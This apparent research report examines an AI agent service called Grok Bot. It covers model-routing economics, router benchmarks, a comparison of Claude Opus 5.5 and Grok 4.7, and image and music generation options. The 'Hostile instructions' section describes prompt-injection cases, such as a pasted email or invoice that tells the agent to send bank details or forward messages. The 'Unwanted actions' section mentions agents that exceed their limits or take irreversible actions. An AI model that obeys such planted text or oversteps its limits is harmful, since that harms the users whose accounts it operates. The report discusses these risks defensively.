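| $1 | $0.88 | $0.67 | $0.92 |
| $4 | $3.58 | $3.58 | $3.83 |
| $20 | $17.98 | $19.10 | $19.35 |

Real checkers make mistakes. If this one missed half of the small model's failures, the cascade would succeed only 93.5% of the time. At $20 per success, it would be worth about $18.67, less than using the large model from the start.

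The formula also counts a failed job as worth nothing, but a failure can do harm. If a failure costs money, the large model is worth using when the value of success plus the cost of failure exceeds $4. A payment reminder might be worth only 50 cents, but if sending it to the wrong customer would cost $20 in goodwill, the large model is the better choice, even though the task is easy and would go to a small model under Musk's rule.

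*SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule in a different form. It multiplies the cost by a factor λ and subtracts the result from the chance of success. λ is the drop in the chance of success that someone would accept to save a dollar, so if a success is worth $4, λ is 0.25. Whoever runs the router sets λ, which can matter as much as the quality of the predictions.

### Cursor Router

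The documented system most similar to Grok Bot's routing is Cursor Router, which Cursor launched on 22 July 2026 for its coding tools. It runs when a programmer selects "Auto" instead of a particular model. There is no public evidence that Grok Bot uses the same code.

There is some reason to suspect a connection, because Cursor runs both services and its router's listed pool includes both models in zayadur's August log, Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5. But Cursor could have used the same models in two separate systems. Lauren also said that all Bots ran on Opus 5.5, which would be a fixed choice rather than a router like this one. Cursor staff did not mention the router when they answered HarryMunro's question about coding agents.

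*How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, by O'Keefe and Volkov, describes a router that looks at the type of task, the recent conversation and the latest tool calls on each turn. A program called Compass then predicts whether the user will be satisfied with the response, and Cursor treats that prediction as a measure of difficulty. Easy turns go to Grok because it is cheap to run.

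For harder turns, the router classifies the work by area (such as databases), task (such as fixing a bug) and special features (such as a visual change). It then compares how the models have done on similar work. Cursor found Opus strong on execution-heavy work such as database queries, Fable on debugging and visual design, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on planning. A more expensive model qualifies only if Cursor is about 75% confident that it beats the cheap model on that kind of work. The router then picks the mix of qualifying models that should add the most quality within a set average cost per turn.

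Cursor trained Compass on hundreds of thousands of turns from real use, counting it as a good sign if the user moved on to the next task and a bad sign if they corrected the agent. In live tests, 96% of the turns Compass rated most likely to succeed got a good sign, compared with 71% of those it rated least likely to succeed. Compass's ratings therefore separate easy work from hard work to some extent.

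This way of measuring success would be less reliable for Grok Bot. A programmer often notices broken code within minutes, but a Bot that processes invoices overnight may get no reaction until the accountant finds the mistake. A user who hasn't noticed an error will move on as if the job had gone well.

The user can choose between three modes, which Cursor describes in its documentation:

- **Cost** keeps the older Auto system and tries to spend as little as possible on tokens.
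- **Balance** weighs quality and speed against cost, and keeps more of the work on Grok.
- **Intelligence** has a larger budget for expensive models on hard tasks.

O'Keefe and Volkov report that Intelligence satisfies users more than Fable does at 68% lower cost, and that Balance outperforms Claude Opus 4.8 at 41% lower cost. The savings depend heavily on the comparison. Cursor's *Model routing* puts the cost per commit (a saved set of code changes) at $4.63 with Balance, $6.76 with Intelligence and $7.34 with Opus 4.8 alone. Intelligence is only 8% cheaper than Opus 4.8 by that measure. All these figures come from the company that sells the router.

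Cursor's pages are also inconsistent about which models Intelligence uses. O'Keefe and Volkov write that it sends demanding work to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but a Cursor help page describes it as "picking among first-party models in the pool". If the help page is correct, the mode recommended for complex work does not use Claude.

### The complaint about Grok 4.5

A user reported in a Cursor forum thread, *Auto router broken, ONLY ever picks Grok 4.5*, that Auto chose Grok 4.5 for everything, from small prompts to large planning jobs. Changing the mode made no difference. The user suspected favouritism, because SpaceX was buying Cursor at the time.

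A staff member replied that this was neither a bug nor bias. They said Auto chooses a model based on internal benchmarks, quality scores and available capacity, and that Grok 4.5 often ranked highest. The modes worked only on Teams and Enterprise plans, so switching between them had no effect for this user. The staff member advised anyone who wanted a particular model to select it by hand.

The reply explains why the modes did nothing, but another user then wrote that their company had an Enterprise account and got Grok 4.5 in every mode. They said everyone at the company had the same problem, and that it was using up the budget much faster than the old Auto had. This may be because Cursor Router is off by default for Enterprise customers and an administrator has to enable it. The company may also have blocked some of the other models. The thread includes no usage records that could confirm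 either explanation.

Even without a fault, the design favours Grok. The router uses Grok by default for easy turns and picks another model only when it has a clear advantage. Customers also cannot block Grok and keep the router. The router first required Grok 4.5, and a later Cursor help page says that it requires Grok 4.6 and that blocking this model disables it. Cursor says the router needs a capable, cheap model to save money. In another forum thread, *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?*, a user said they could not use Auto at all because their employer had not approved Grok.

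Cursor also hides the name of the chosen model by default so that people judge the result on its merits. A team's administrators can show the name. Hiding the name may well reduce prejudice against particular models, but it also makes favouritism harder to notice.

### How well routers work in tests

Researchers often compare a router with the best single model, used for every question, and with an "oracle", an imaginary router that already knows which models will answer correctly. No real router can match the oracle, but the gap between them shows how much the router's choices could improve.

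*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 routers on 8,400 questions from 44 categories. All fell short of the oracle, mainly because they often chose a larger model when a small one would have been enough. Two cut costs by about 35% while losing less than 2% of accuracy, but another cost 378% as much as its best model would have and was no more accurate. With many routers, a typo or paraphrase could send the same question to a different model. Commercial routers had no clear advantage. Microsoft's came first overall, the one built into GPT-5 came seventh and Not Diamond's came last.

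*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 models and about 400,000 recorded answers. Several recent methods, including the commercial router OpenRouter, did not beat the best single model. For the part of the test that ignored cost, *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives average scores of 48.8% for choosing a model at random, 68.0% for the best single model, 71.9% for the best router and 91.6% for the oracle. That part used 20 small models of similar size, so no model was far ahead of the rest, which should have made it easier for routing to help.

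More sophisticated routers have not closed the gap. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five sets of questions. The top five differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points, and the best setups were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. One of the strongest methods simply looked up similar past questions. When the researchers gave eight routers ten times as much training data, along with other improvements, accuracy rose by only 1.24 points on average. They think the routers mostly learn which models are good in general, and little about which one will get a particular question right.

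Routers have more trouble choosing well when questions are unfamiliar. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reports that, ignoring cost, none of the tested routers beat the best single model on a new kind of data. Grok Bot may face this problem often, because its users can ask for almost any kind of office work.

Most of these tests used single questions, but *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a router for agents' tool calls. The router chose among eight models and got 78.3% of the calls right, compared with 75.6% for the best single model, at 59% lower cost. It added at most about 17 milliseconds per decision. Price was also a poor guide to ability in the tests. GPT-5.4 cost more than GPT-5.3-chat and was slightly less accurate, and some models with low prices per token were expensive to use because they wrote so much.

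Routers therefore have a better record of saving money than of improving results. Companies claim savings of up to 30% in some cases, according to Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026). A router would do more to make Grok Bot cheaper than to improve its results, so running every Bot on one very good model, as Lauren described, is a sensible choice if SpaceX wants the best outcome and cares little about cost.

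### Misjudged difficulty in long jobs

A task's difficulty is harder to judge when an agent does the work, because much of it appears only after the work has begun. Son and colleagues give the example of two similar bug reports, where one bug comes from a typo and the other requires changes across a whole program. No router can reliably tell from the descriptions alone which is which.

One router first lets a cheap model explore the task for three turns. A second program then uses the record of those turns to predict whether the cheap model will finish the job. If the chances look poor, an expensive model starts again from the original request. The tests used real software bugs and a scale on which 1 means matching the expensive model's success rate at the cheap model's cost, and 0 means doing no better than a simple mix of the two. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the cheap model, the router scored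 0.78, about 0.15 more than a version that used only the task description.

A wrong choice also matters more when each step depends on the last. The invoice job took at least four model calls. If each has a 90% chance of success and the agent never recovers from an error, the job succeeds 66% of the time, compared with 89% if each call has a 97% chance. Agents recover from some errors, but others are permanent. Agarwal and colleagues describe an agent that could confuse "buy" with "sell" in a stock order, or buy ten times too many shares.

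### Switching models halfway through

A router can choose one model for the whole job or choose again at every step. Choosing at every step can save money on easy steps, but *MTRouter* (2026) points out that a choice can affect the outcome dozens of steps later. For example, a small model might copy the wrong invoice number into its notes, and a large model might later use that number. The MTRouter system switches between models during a job, but it succeeded with fewer switches than an earlier router, Router-R1.

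Handing unfinished work to a better model does not always fix it. Son and colleagues restart the job partly because earlier research found that a strong model can pick up a weak model's mistakes from its reasoning. A clean restart is easy with a copy of some code, but much harder once a Bot has changed customer records or replied to emails, because the second model has to find out what the first one did.

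Switching models also loses the benefit of prompt caching. The provider can save its processed form of the conversation so that the same model can continue more quickly and cheaply, but another model cannot use the saved work. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) explains that providers typically charge a reduced rate for the saved history if the same model continues, but the full rate for everything a new model has to read.

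Suppose a large model's first reading of a long conversation costs 50 cents and continuing from its cache costs 5 cents, while a small model's first reading costs 20 cents. Passing one easy step to the small model then costs four times as much in reading charges as staying with the large one. *TurnCost* (2026) also argues that, for coding agents, continuing with a strong model can cost less than starting on a weaker one.

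Caching saves the most in long jobs. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured caching at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in more than 500 agent research sessions and found that the benefits grew steadily with prompt length. A good router therefore has to track which models have already processed the conversation. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes a router that estimates how much of the text each model still has cached, even if that model was last used several turns earlier.

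Frequent switching can still be worthwhile. Agarwal and colleagues replayed conversations with realistic cache discounts and found that choosing a model at every turn worked best. Staying with the current model while it seemed good enough cost 7.3% more for similar accuracy. Choosing once at the start cost 19% less but lowered the share of correct calls by 5.7 percentage points. However, most requests in their data were short. A Bot that has spent an hour reading emails and web pages has a much longer history, so switching would cost it more.

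### The seller's incentives

The decision rule works best for the customer when whoever benefits from success also pays for the model. In a subscription service, the customer benefits but the seller pays for the computing. With the same illustrative figures, a user who retries until the job is done costs the seller about 2 cents with the small model and 31 cents with the large one. The seller saves money by choosing the small model, even if the job is worth $20 to the user and each failure wastes their time.

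*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyses this conflict mathematically. In its model, the seller chooses between a standard model and a slower reasoning model, and the user can retry or give up. The seller's cheapest choice often differs from the one the user prefers, especially when unhappy users are unlikely to cancel. In extreme cases, the seller can save money by making the service slower, because people then use it less. Mahmood also finds that cascades are rarely the seller's best option. The cascades in the paper have no automatic checker, so the user has to find the mistakes and ask again.

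SpaceX has a further reason to favour its own models, because it pays Anthropic when a Bot uses Claude. It also wants Grok to succeed, and every job a Bot gives to Grok provides practical experience with the model. But a Bot that keeps making mistakes would drive away customers, and SpaceX is competing for them with Meta and others. So far it does not seem to have put its own models first, since Opus 5.5 apparently got the main job in October.

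## Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 compared

Published tests support using Claude Opus 5.5 instead of Grok 4.7 for most agent work, if Opus has enough time to reason. Its lead looks large in long terminal jobs and smaller in office work, which is Grok Bot's main use. Grok may be better at a few specialised jobs.

Musk cited no test when he announced the change, and neither Constantin nor Dellinger mentions a test of Grok Bot before and after it. The evidence comes from tests of the two models outside Grok Bot.

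### What the makers claim

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 a day later. SpaceXAI's launch figures therefore compare Grok with older Claude models.

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a larger model than Grok 4.6, trained for longer and on harder problems, many of which take hours to solve. The company claims Grok 4.7 checks its work more carefully and manages long conversations better. SpaceXAI also confirms it trained the model to understand Grok Bot's harness, which may give it an advantage there that wouldn't appear in tests run outside the harness.

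Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that the model matches Claude Fable 5.1, the company's previous flagship, on most work. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had to make every page in a web app load faster. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements that also changed how the app behaved. An outside tester used Opus 5.5 to convert 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. Anthropic chose these examples for a launch, so they are weak evidence of how the model performs on an average job.

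### Overall scores

Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, ranked Opus 5.5 first in its Intelligence Index on 27 October, with 58 points. The index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and its GPT-6.1 Sol 55. All three ran at maximum effort, the setting that lets a model reason for longest.

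The published results do not list Grok 4.7. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. If Artificial Analysis included Grok 4.7, the model scored no more than 50, at least 8 points behind Opus 5.5.

The two companies' models had been closer in August. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) scored Grok 4.6 at 61 and Opus 5 at 63 on an earlier version of the index. Scores from different versions are not comparable, but the small gap in August helps explain why Grok Bot might have used both models then.

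AA-Omniscience, one part of the index, allows a more direct comparison. It tests factual knowledge, and a model gains points for correct answers, loses points for wrong ones and loses nothing for declining to answer. Cross (2026), in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success*, cites Artificial Analysis' finding that Grok 4.7 answered 47% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 29%, meaning that it answered 29% of the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining. Out of 100 questions, Grok would get 47 right and about 15 wrong, for a score of about 32.

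Opus 5.5 scored 48 on a slightly revised version of the test, on which models score 2 points lower on average. That is a clear lead of about 16 points. The lead matters for an agent because a Bot that invents a supplier's payment terms can do more damage than one that asks its owner.

### Coding and long terminal jobs

Fable 5.1 allows an indirect comparison of the two models on more tests. SpaceXAI published Fable 5.1's scores next to Grok 4.7's, and Opus 5.5 seems to be at least as good as Fable 5.1 overall. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Opus 5.5 is ahead of Fable 5.1 on most of Anthropic's tests, and Artificial Analysis also ranked it higher.

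SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.7 at "xHigh" effort, except on DeepSWE, where it used "high". It lists Fable 5.1 at maximum effort.

| Test | Type of work | Grok 4.7 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs of several hours in a terminal | 38.0% | 57.9% |
| CursorBench 4.0 | Long coding tasks | 46.3% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office projects of several hours | 1,657 | 1,678 |
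| GDPval | Tasks from many professions | 1,695 | 1,735 |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinical reasoning | 56.7% | 62.1% |
| EEBench | Electrical engineering | 64.0% | 56.4% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal work | 19.6% | 6.7% |

Fable 5.1 beats Grok 4.7 on five of the eight tests by SpaceXAI's own figures. The largest gap is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Fable 5.1 leads by about 20 percentage points. Opus 5.5 would have the same lead if it only matched Fable 5.1. In Artificial Analysis' results, the best score on this test was Kimi K3.1 Pro's 67%, so Opus 5.5 scored no higher. Opus 5.5's lead over Grok is therefore probably between 20 and 29 points, although testers can get different results from the same model.

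An older version of the test, 2.1, had become too easy to separate the strongest models, so it would not have shown this gap. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* ranked Opus 5.5 first on 1 October with 87.64%, but Artificial Analysis had already measured 88.4% for Grok 4.6 in August. Grok 4.6 scored only 20.3% on version 4.0, according to SpaceXAI.

Grok trails Fable 5.1 by 5.5 points on CursorBench. Cursor developed the test, so any bias would probably favor Grok. The two models are nearly tied on DeepSWE.

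Artificial Analysis' results for FrontierCode 2.0 are independent evidence that Opus 5.5 is good at coding. The test has 132 private tasks from real software projects, and an attempt counts only if the project's maintainers would accept the change. Opus 5.5 came first with 46%. Three other models, none of them Grok, tied for second with 42%, or about five fewer tasks.

Cross stresses that Grok 4.7 fails more long coding tasks than it completes. The same is true of Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode, so a Bot's code needs checking whichever model wrote it.

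### Office work

AA-Briefcase is one of the closest published tests to the work SpaceX advertises for Grok Bot. Artificial Analysis (2026) built it around projects that would take weeks, each with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. Graders assess the correctness of the work, the quality of the analysis and the presentation.

The scores use the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. Fable 5.1's 21-point lead over Grok 4.7 means it would win about 53% of direct comparisons. Its 40-point lead on GDPval, which uses tasks from lawyers, nurses, financial analysts and other professionals, corresponds to about 56%.

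Opus 5.5 may have a larger lead over Grok 4.7 than Fable 5.1 does, but the best AA-Briefcase score in October was 1,812, by Claude Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic's cheaper line of models. Even if Opus 5.5 scored just below that, it would win only about 71% of comparisons with Grok 4.7. Someone who gives a Bot several projects a week would still notice the improvement.

Opus 5.5 did not come first on any of the index's three office-work tests:

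- Sonnet 5.5 led on AA-Briefcase.
- Gemini 4 Argon led with 78% on AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on workflows in online business software.
- Meta's Muse Wonder Full led with 33% on GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about long documents.

Opus 5.5 may have been a close second on some of these. But if SpaceX really chose the best model for each task, it would have reason to try at least three other models for office work.

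A model's overall rank can also be misleading. GPT-6 Astra finished one point behind Opus 5.5 in the October index, but it scored 1,542 in SpaceXAI's GDPval results, compared with 1,695 for Grok 4.7. At those scores, Grok would win about 71% of comparisons with Astra.

Grok's strongest case is legal work, where it completed 19.6% of the tasks on the Harvey benchmark, almost three times as many as Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 could be much better than Fable 5.1 at this, so Grok would not necessarily beat it. Cross calculates that a team would need about five attempts for each success, with about 81,000 tokens of output per attempt. Someone would also have to recognise the successful attempt, which may take a lawyer.

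### Computer use

Clicking and typing on websites requires different skills from terminal work, because the model must read a screenshot, find the right button and detect when a page has not loaded.

Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, *System Card* (2026), describes gains over Opus 5 in computer use. SpaceXAI's launch post gives no computer-use score for Grok 4.7, so the companies' launch claims do not show which model is better at it. Either model could be far ahead, especially as SpaceXAI trained Grok on the software that controls a Bot's screen.

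### The effort setting

Most of these results come from high or maximum effort, and Grok Bot may use a lower setting. In October, Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort but only 35 at low effort. The low-effort score was one point below that of Claude Haiku 5.5, a much smaller model, at maximum effort. Running Opus 5.5 at maximum effort cost $10.04 per task, about ten times as much as at low effort.

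Lauren did not say which effort setting the Bots use with Opus 5.5. In zayadur's August log, Grok Bot ran Opus 5 on "low" and Grok 4.6 on "high". If Cursor kept low effort for Opus 5.5, its advantage over Grok 4.7 could be small, or Grok 4.7 could be better. Users therefore can't tell how capable their Bot is from the name "Opus 5.5" alone.

GPT-6.1 Sol can reach a high score more cheaply. At maximum effort it scored 55 for $1.27 per task, only 29 cents more than Opus 5.5 costs at low effort. It would be an obvious candidate for Grok Bot if OpenAI had not moved to withdraw its models from Cursor-managed use.

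Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) found that the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 at the default effort setting, but more at the maximum.

### Speed and context length

Both makers advertise speed but compare against different models. Claude Platform Docs' *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* says the model generates output more than 30% faster than Opus 5. SpaceXAI calls Grok 4.7 "twice as fast" as comparable models and says it runs at the same speed as Grok 4.6. It also sells a version that runs at twice that speed. Without figures in tokens per second for both, these claims do not show which model is faster.

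The time a job takes also depends on how much the model writes. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 usually needs fewer tokens than Opus 5 for the same task. Grok 4.7 writes far more per task than Grok 4.6, roughly doubling the cost at the highest effort, according to Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026). Since its speed per token has not changed, jobs at that setting probably also take much longer.

In August, Grok 4.6 finished AA-Briefcase tasks in about 53 turns on average, compared with 103 for Opus 5 at maximum effort. Fewer turns mean fewer pauses while the software runs a tool call, but Grok 4.7 is larger and may not finish in as few turns.

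Opus 5.5 has a context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, of 1 million tokens, which Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* equates to about 1,500 A4 pages. Grok 4.7's is 500,000 tokens, or about 750 pages. The unpaid invoice job would fill only a small part of either window. The difference could matter when a Bot compares hundreds of contracts or has been reading web pages for hours, because software must shorten or drop earlier material once the window is full.

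### Hostile instructions

A Bot browses with its owner's logins, so its model needs to resist prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its system card. This is an improvement over the Claude model in the August log, but it does not show that Opus 5.5 is better than Grok.

Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the model is stronger against attacks in web pages and tool results but weaker when users paste the hostile text into the chat. For example, someone might paste in a supplier's email and ask the Bot to deal with it. If the email contains an instruction to send bank details to a new address, the model may treat that instruction as part of the user's request.

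This weakness could cause problems for Grok Bot because pasted text arrives inside the user's own message. The text might therefore not be labelled as outside content, and Auto Review might treat it as a genuine request. Letting the Bot open the email in Gmail, where the label applies, would be safer. SpaceX could also reduce the risk by changing the Bot's instructions, since Anthropic's prompting guide lists the handling of pasted text among the behaviours that developers may need to adjust for.

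SpaceXAI's launch post has no prompt-injection results. In it, the company calls Grok 4.7 the strongest model it has tested on refusals and on resistance to jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get a model to break its rules. On SpaceXAI's own cybersecurity test, the model let through 3.3% of risky requests. These results concern harmful requests from the user. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the instruction may be hidden in a document such as an invoice and look harmless, such as "forward this message". A model that is good at refusing to write malware could still follow such an instruction.

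### Unwanted actions

Even without an attacker, an agent can delete the wrong file or email the wrong customer. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given. It also achieved the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which tests models in simulated scenarios (roughly 2,000, according to Franzen).

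These are desirable qualities in a Bot with access to someone's accounts, but Anthropic designed the audit and ran it on its own model. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its usual outside safeguards, and according to the system card, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, so some of the difference may be because it is less cautious in general.

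In an outside evaluation, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to study whether it could greatly speed up AI research. The evaluation's summary explicitly does not address whether the model has particular alignment properties, meaning whether it reliably behaves as its makers intend.

### The strongest models in December

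The case for Opus 5.5 was strongest in October, when it led the Intelligence Index. By December, the strongest public models also included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A service that always used the best model would have had to test both against Opus 5.5 on its own jobs. Cursor is well placed to run such a test because it can give several models the same task inside Grok Bot's harness and compare the results. The test would also show whether training Grok 4.7 for that harness makes up for its lower scores elsewhere.

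## Image and music generation through Midjourney and Suno

There is no public evidence that Grok Bot has used Midjourney or Suno. By November 2026 a Bot could make pictures and short videos on request, but SpaceXAI had not named the models that produced them. SpaceXAI's own Grok Imagine models are the most likely source. The company had not documented any way for a Bot to generate a song.

### How a Bot orders a picture or a song

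Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 can compete for the same job because both work in text. Grok 4.7 accepts text and images but produces only text, according to SpaceXSI's *Release Notes*, and Claude models also answer in text. A Bot therefore needs a separate generator for pictures and music, whichever language model it runs on. The language model stays in charge and calls the generator as a tool, much as it calls Gmail:

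1. **Decide whether to generate anything.** According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, a Bot creates images only when the user asks. If the user wants to see what a real product looks like, the Bot searches for a photo, and xAI recommends an interactive page for charts.
2. **Write the prompt.** "Make a cover for our rye loaf" becomes a fuller description of the bread, the light and the background. Generators expect different instructions. Midjourney takes a description plus settings such as the picture's shape, while Suno can take lyrics and a musical style separately.
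3. **Send the request and wait.** A video can take minutes. With SpaceXAI's API, xAI explains, the software gets a request ID, uses it to check whether the clip is ready, and then receives a web address for the file.
4. **Collect the file.** Grok Bot saves video clips as MP4 files and posts them in the chat.
5. **Check the result.** The language model can look at a picture, notice that the loaf is the wrong shape and send a corrected prompt, perhaps with the first picture as a reference.

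The last step is harder with music. Grok 4.7 has no audio input, so a Bot running on it could not hear a badly sung chorus the way it could see a badly drawn loaf. It could measure the song's length with an ordinary program and check the words with a speech-to-text model, but the owner would have to judge the tune.

Choosing the best image or music generator automatically is harder than choosing a coding model. A router for coding can learn from which model's code passed the tests, but no such test exists for an attractive cover. Switching generators can also make a series of pictures inconsistent, since a second generator may draw the same mascot differently. The choice can also affect whether the user may use the file commercially, because each company sets its own terms.

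### Has SpaceX connected them?

On 7 October, Lauren confirmed only the use of Claude, and SpaceXAI's later documents do not confirm the use of Midjourney or Suno. The company's list of announcements, which appears with its *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), had no entry for either by early November. This is weak evidence against their use, because the list also omitted Grok Bot's switch to Opus 5.5.

xAI's user guide, last updated on 19 November, is more informative. It describes image and video creation in detail without naming a model or provider. Clips run from 1 to 15 seconds, with a default of 6, and come in 480p unless the user asks for 720p. A Bot can work from a description, from a first frame, from a first and last frame, or from up to 14 reference images.

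SpaceXAI probably makes Grok Bot's videos itself, since these options resemble Grok Imagine's. SpaceXAI's current video model, Grok Imagine Video 1.5, also works from text, a starting image or references. MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, listed 480p and 720p as the resolutions of the earlier Grok Imagine 1.0. By contrast, Midjourney's first video model, released in June 2025, animated a still image into a clip of about five seconds.

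The guide has less information about which generator makes the still images. Users can ask for square, wide or tall images, which almost any generator can produce. SpaceX could send some of these requests to Midjourney without changing the instructions.

Suno would be harder to add without users noticing. The guide lists even the video player's playback speeds and covers attaching audio files, but it has no instructions for creating music, so Suno was probably not generally available in Grok Bot by 19 November. SpaceX could still have been testing it with a few users, though no dated user reports of a Suno song or a Midjourney picture from Grok Bot have surfaced.

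*Midjourney could be coming to Grok soon* (Tom's Guide, 2024) reported that Musk had been hinting at a collaboration with Midjourney since February 2024, and that a developer news service had found the word "Midjourney" in Grok's source code. Neither company had confirmed a deal. In December 2024, xAI released its own image model, code-named Aurora, for the Grok chatbot.

### Who can get access

Musk grouped Midjourney and Suno with "other leading APIs", but neither company had an API open to the public in July 2026.

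Midjourney's rules were stricter than Suno's. On 25 July, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded a clause in Midjourney's community guidelines that limits each person to one account and prohibits API access. Midjourney may have been planning an exception for businesses. Apiframe's *Does Midjourney have an API?* cites a July 2025 announcement that Midjourney was looking into an enterprise API. Apiframe is a vendor in this market, and its post does not establish that Midjourney later offered one.

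Suno's developer API was at an early stage. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno explores developer API* reported that Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, had invited developers on 1 July to apply for early access. Brody wrote that Suno wanted "to hear from you before we start building" and would begin with a small group of chosen partners. Musk's announcement came 14 weeks later. SpaceX could have been one of those partners. The programme's price and conditions were not public when Brody posted.

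SpaceX could have private agreements with Midjourney and Suno, although it has not published any. There are precedents for both companies. Microsoft added Suno to its Copilot assistant in December 2023, long before Suno invited developers to apply for an API, and Meta announced in August 2025 that it would license Midjourney's technology.

### SpaceXAI's own generators

SpaceX already has a capable alternative to Midjourney, Imagine Image 2.0, which it released on 7 August 2026, four days before Grok Bot. Developers can choose low or medium quality, or leave the choice to the system, which uses low for new images and medium for edits. According to xAI, an edit can combine up to five source images, for instance to put a product from one photo into the setting of another.

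The video model can produce clips in 1080p through the API, a higher resolution than the Grok Bot guide offers. When a developer supplies only text, the model first creates a still image and then animates it, so a poor image can spoil the clip. A user who cares about the details may do better to approve a still before asking the Bot to animate it.

*xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* put the price of Grok Imagine 1.0 at $4.20 per minute of video with sound, compared with $30 for OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. Grok took 110 seconds on average to make a video, about a quarter of Sora's time, though Vidu Q2 took 39 seconds. These figures date from early 2026 and concern an older model, but they show why SpaceX might keep using its own generator for ordinary requests.

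In late 2025, users began making sexualised images of real people with Grok Imagine without their consent. TechSpot cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about three million revealing pictures, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. X added safeguards, which many users reportedly bypassed, and the European Commission opened an investigation. Grok Bot now applies content rules that often block requests naming real people, brands or trademarked characters. SpaceX would still need such rules if it bought images from Midjourney, because it would be delivering them to its own users.

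SpaceXAI offers much less in music. Its release notes up to 13 November cover speech recognition, speech generation and voice cloning, but no music model. MindStudio reports that Grok Imagine 1.0 could add background music, voices and sound effects to its videos. This might be enough for a short advertisement, but it doesn't replace Suno, which can write and perform a whole song with vocals. Suno would therefore give Grok Bot a new ability, while Midjourney would mainly add a different visual style.

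### Ownership and commercial use

Midjourney and Suno both publish terms for their own subscribers. Those terms would not automatically apply to someone who gets a picture or song through Grok Bot under a contract between SpaceX and either company.

| Source of the file | Terms for the Grok Bot user | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | The user's agreement for Grok Bot | Whether this is the generator the Bot uses |
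| Midjourney or Suno, through SpaceX | The same agreement, with any limits that SpaceX has to pass on | Whether a contract exists, and what it allows |
| The user's own Midjourney or Suno account | That company's subscriber terms as well as the Grok Bot terms | Whether that company would permit a Bot to use the account |

Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* do not specify who owns a Bot's output. Their definition of "Customer Data" includes what the customer submits but does not mention what the Bot creates. These terms only supplement the customer's main agreement, which may specify the owner. But that agreement could not give the user more rights to a Suno song than SpaceX had obtained from Suno.

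For Midjourney's own subscribers, ownership of images depends partly on company revenue. ConductAtlas describes a clause under which companies with higher revenue own their images only if they have a suitable plan. The threshold has been $1 million a year, and companies above it need one of the more expensive subscriptions. Terms.Law's *Can I use Midjourney images commercially on the $10 Basic plan?* explains that Midjourney also takes a licence to copy and adapt its users' prompts and images.

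These rules may have changed. The tracker ConductAtlas recorded in April 2026 that Midjourney had removed large parts of its terms, including the sections on age and content rights. But Midjourney's *Terms of Service* include an age section, so the company may have restored the text, or the record may be wrong. A business should check the current wording before it puts an image on its packaging.

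Suno lets paying subscribers use their songs commercially but limits songs made on its free plan to non-commercial use. If SpaceX supplied the song, the user would need to know whether a Grok Bot subscription carried the same commercial permission, but SpaceX has not published an answer.

Ownership under a contract is also different from copyright. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over a work to make them its author. The bakery in the earlier example might have the right to use its generated cover but be unable to stop a competitor from copying it. The bakery would have a better claim to parts that a person made, such as a hand-drawn logo or a substantial edit.

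### Using your own account through a Bot

A Midjourney subscriber who doesn't want to wait for SpaceX could ask a Bot to open Midjourney in its browser, using the subscriber's own login, and make the picture there.

A Bot that clicks through Midjourney's website to generate images would probably break Midjourney's rules, which Terms.Law reports forbid using automated tools to access the service or generate images. Cursor makes customers responsible for following the terms of any outside service, so the user would bear the consequences if Midjourney closed the account. It is safer for the user to generate the picture in Midjourney and give the file to the Bot. Subscribers to Suno should check its rules on automation before they let a Bot use their account.

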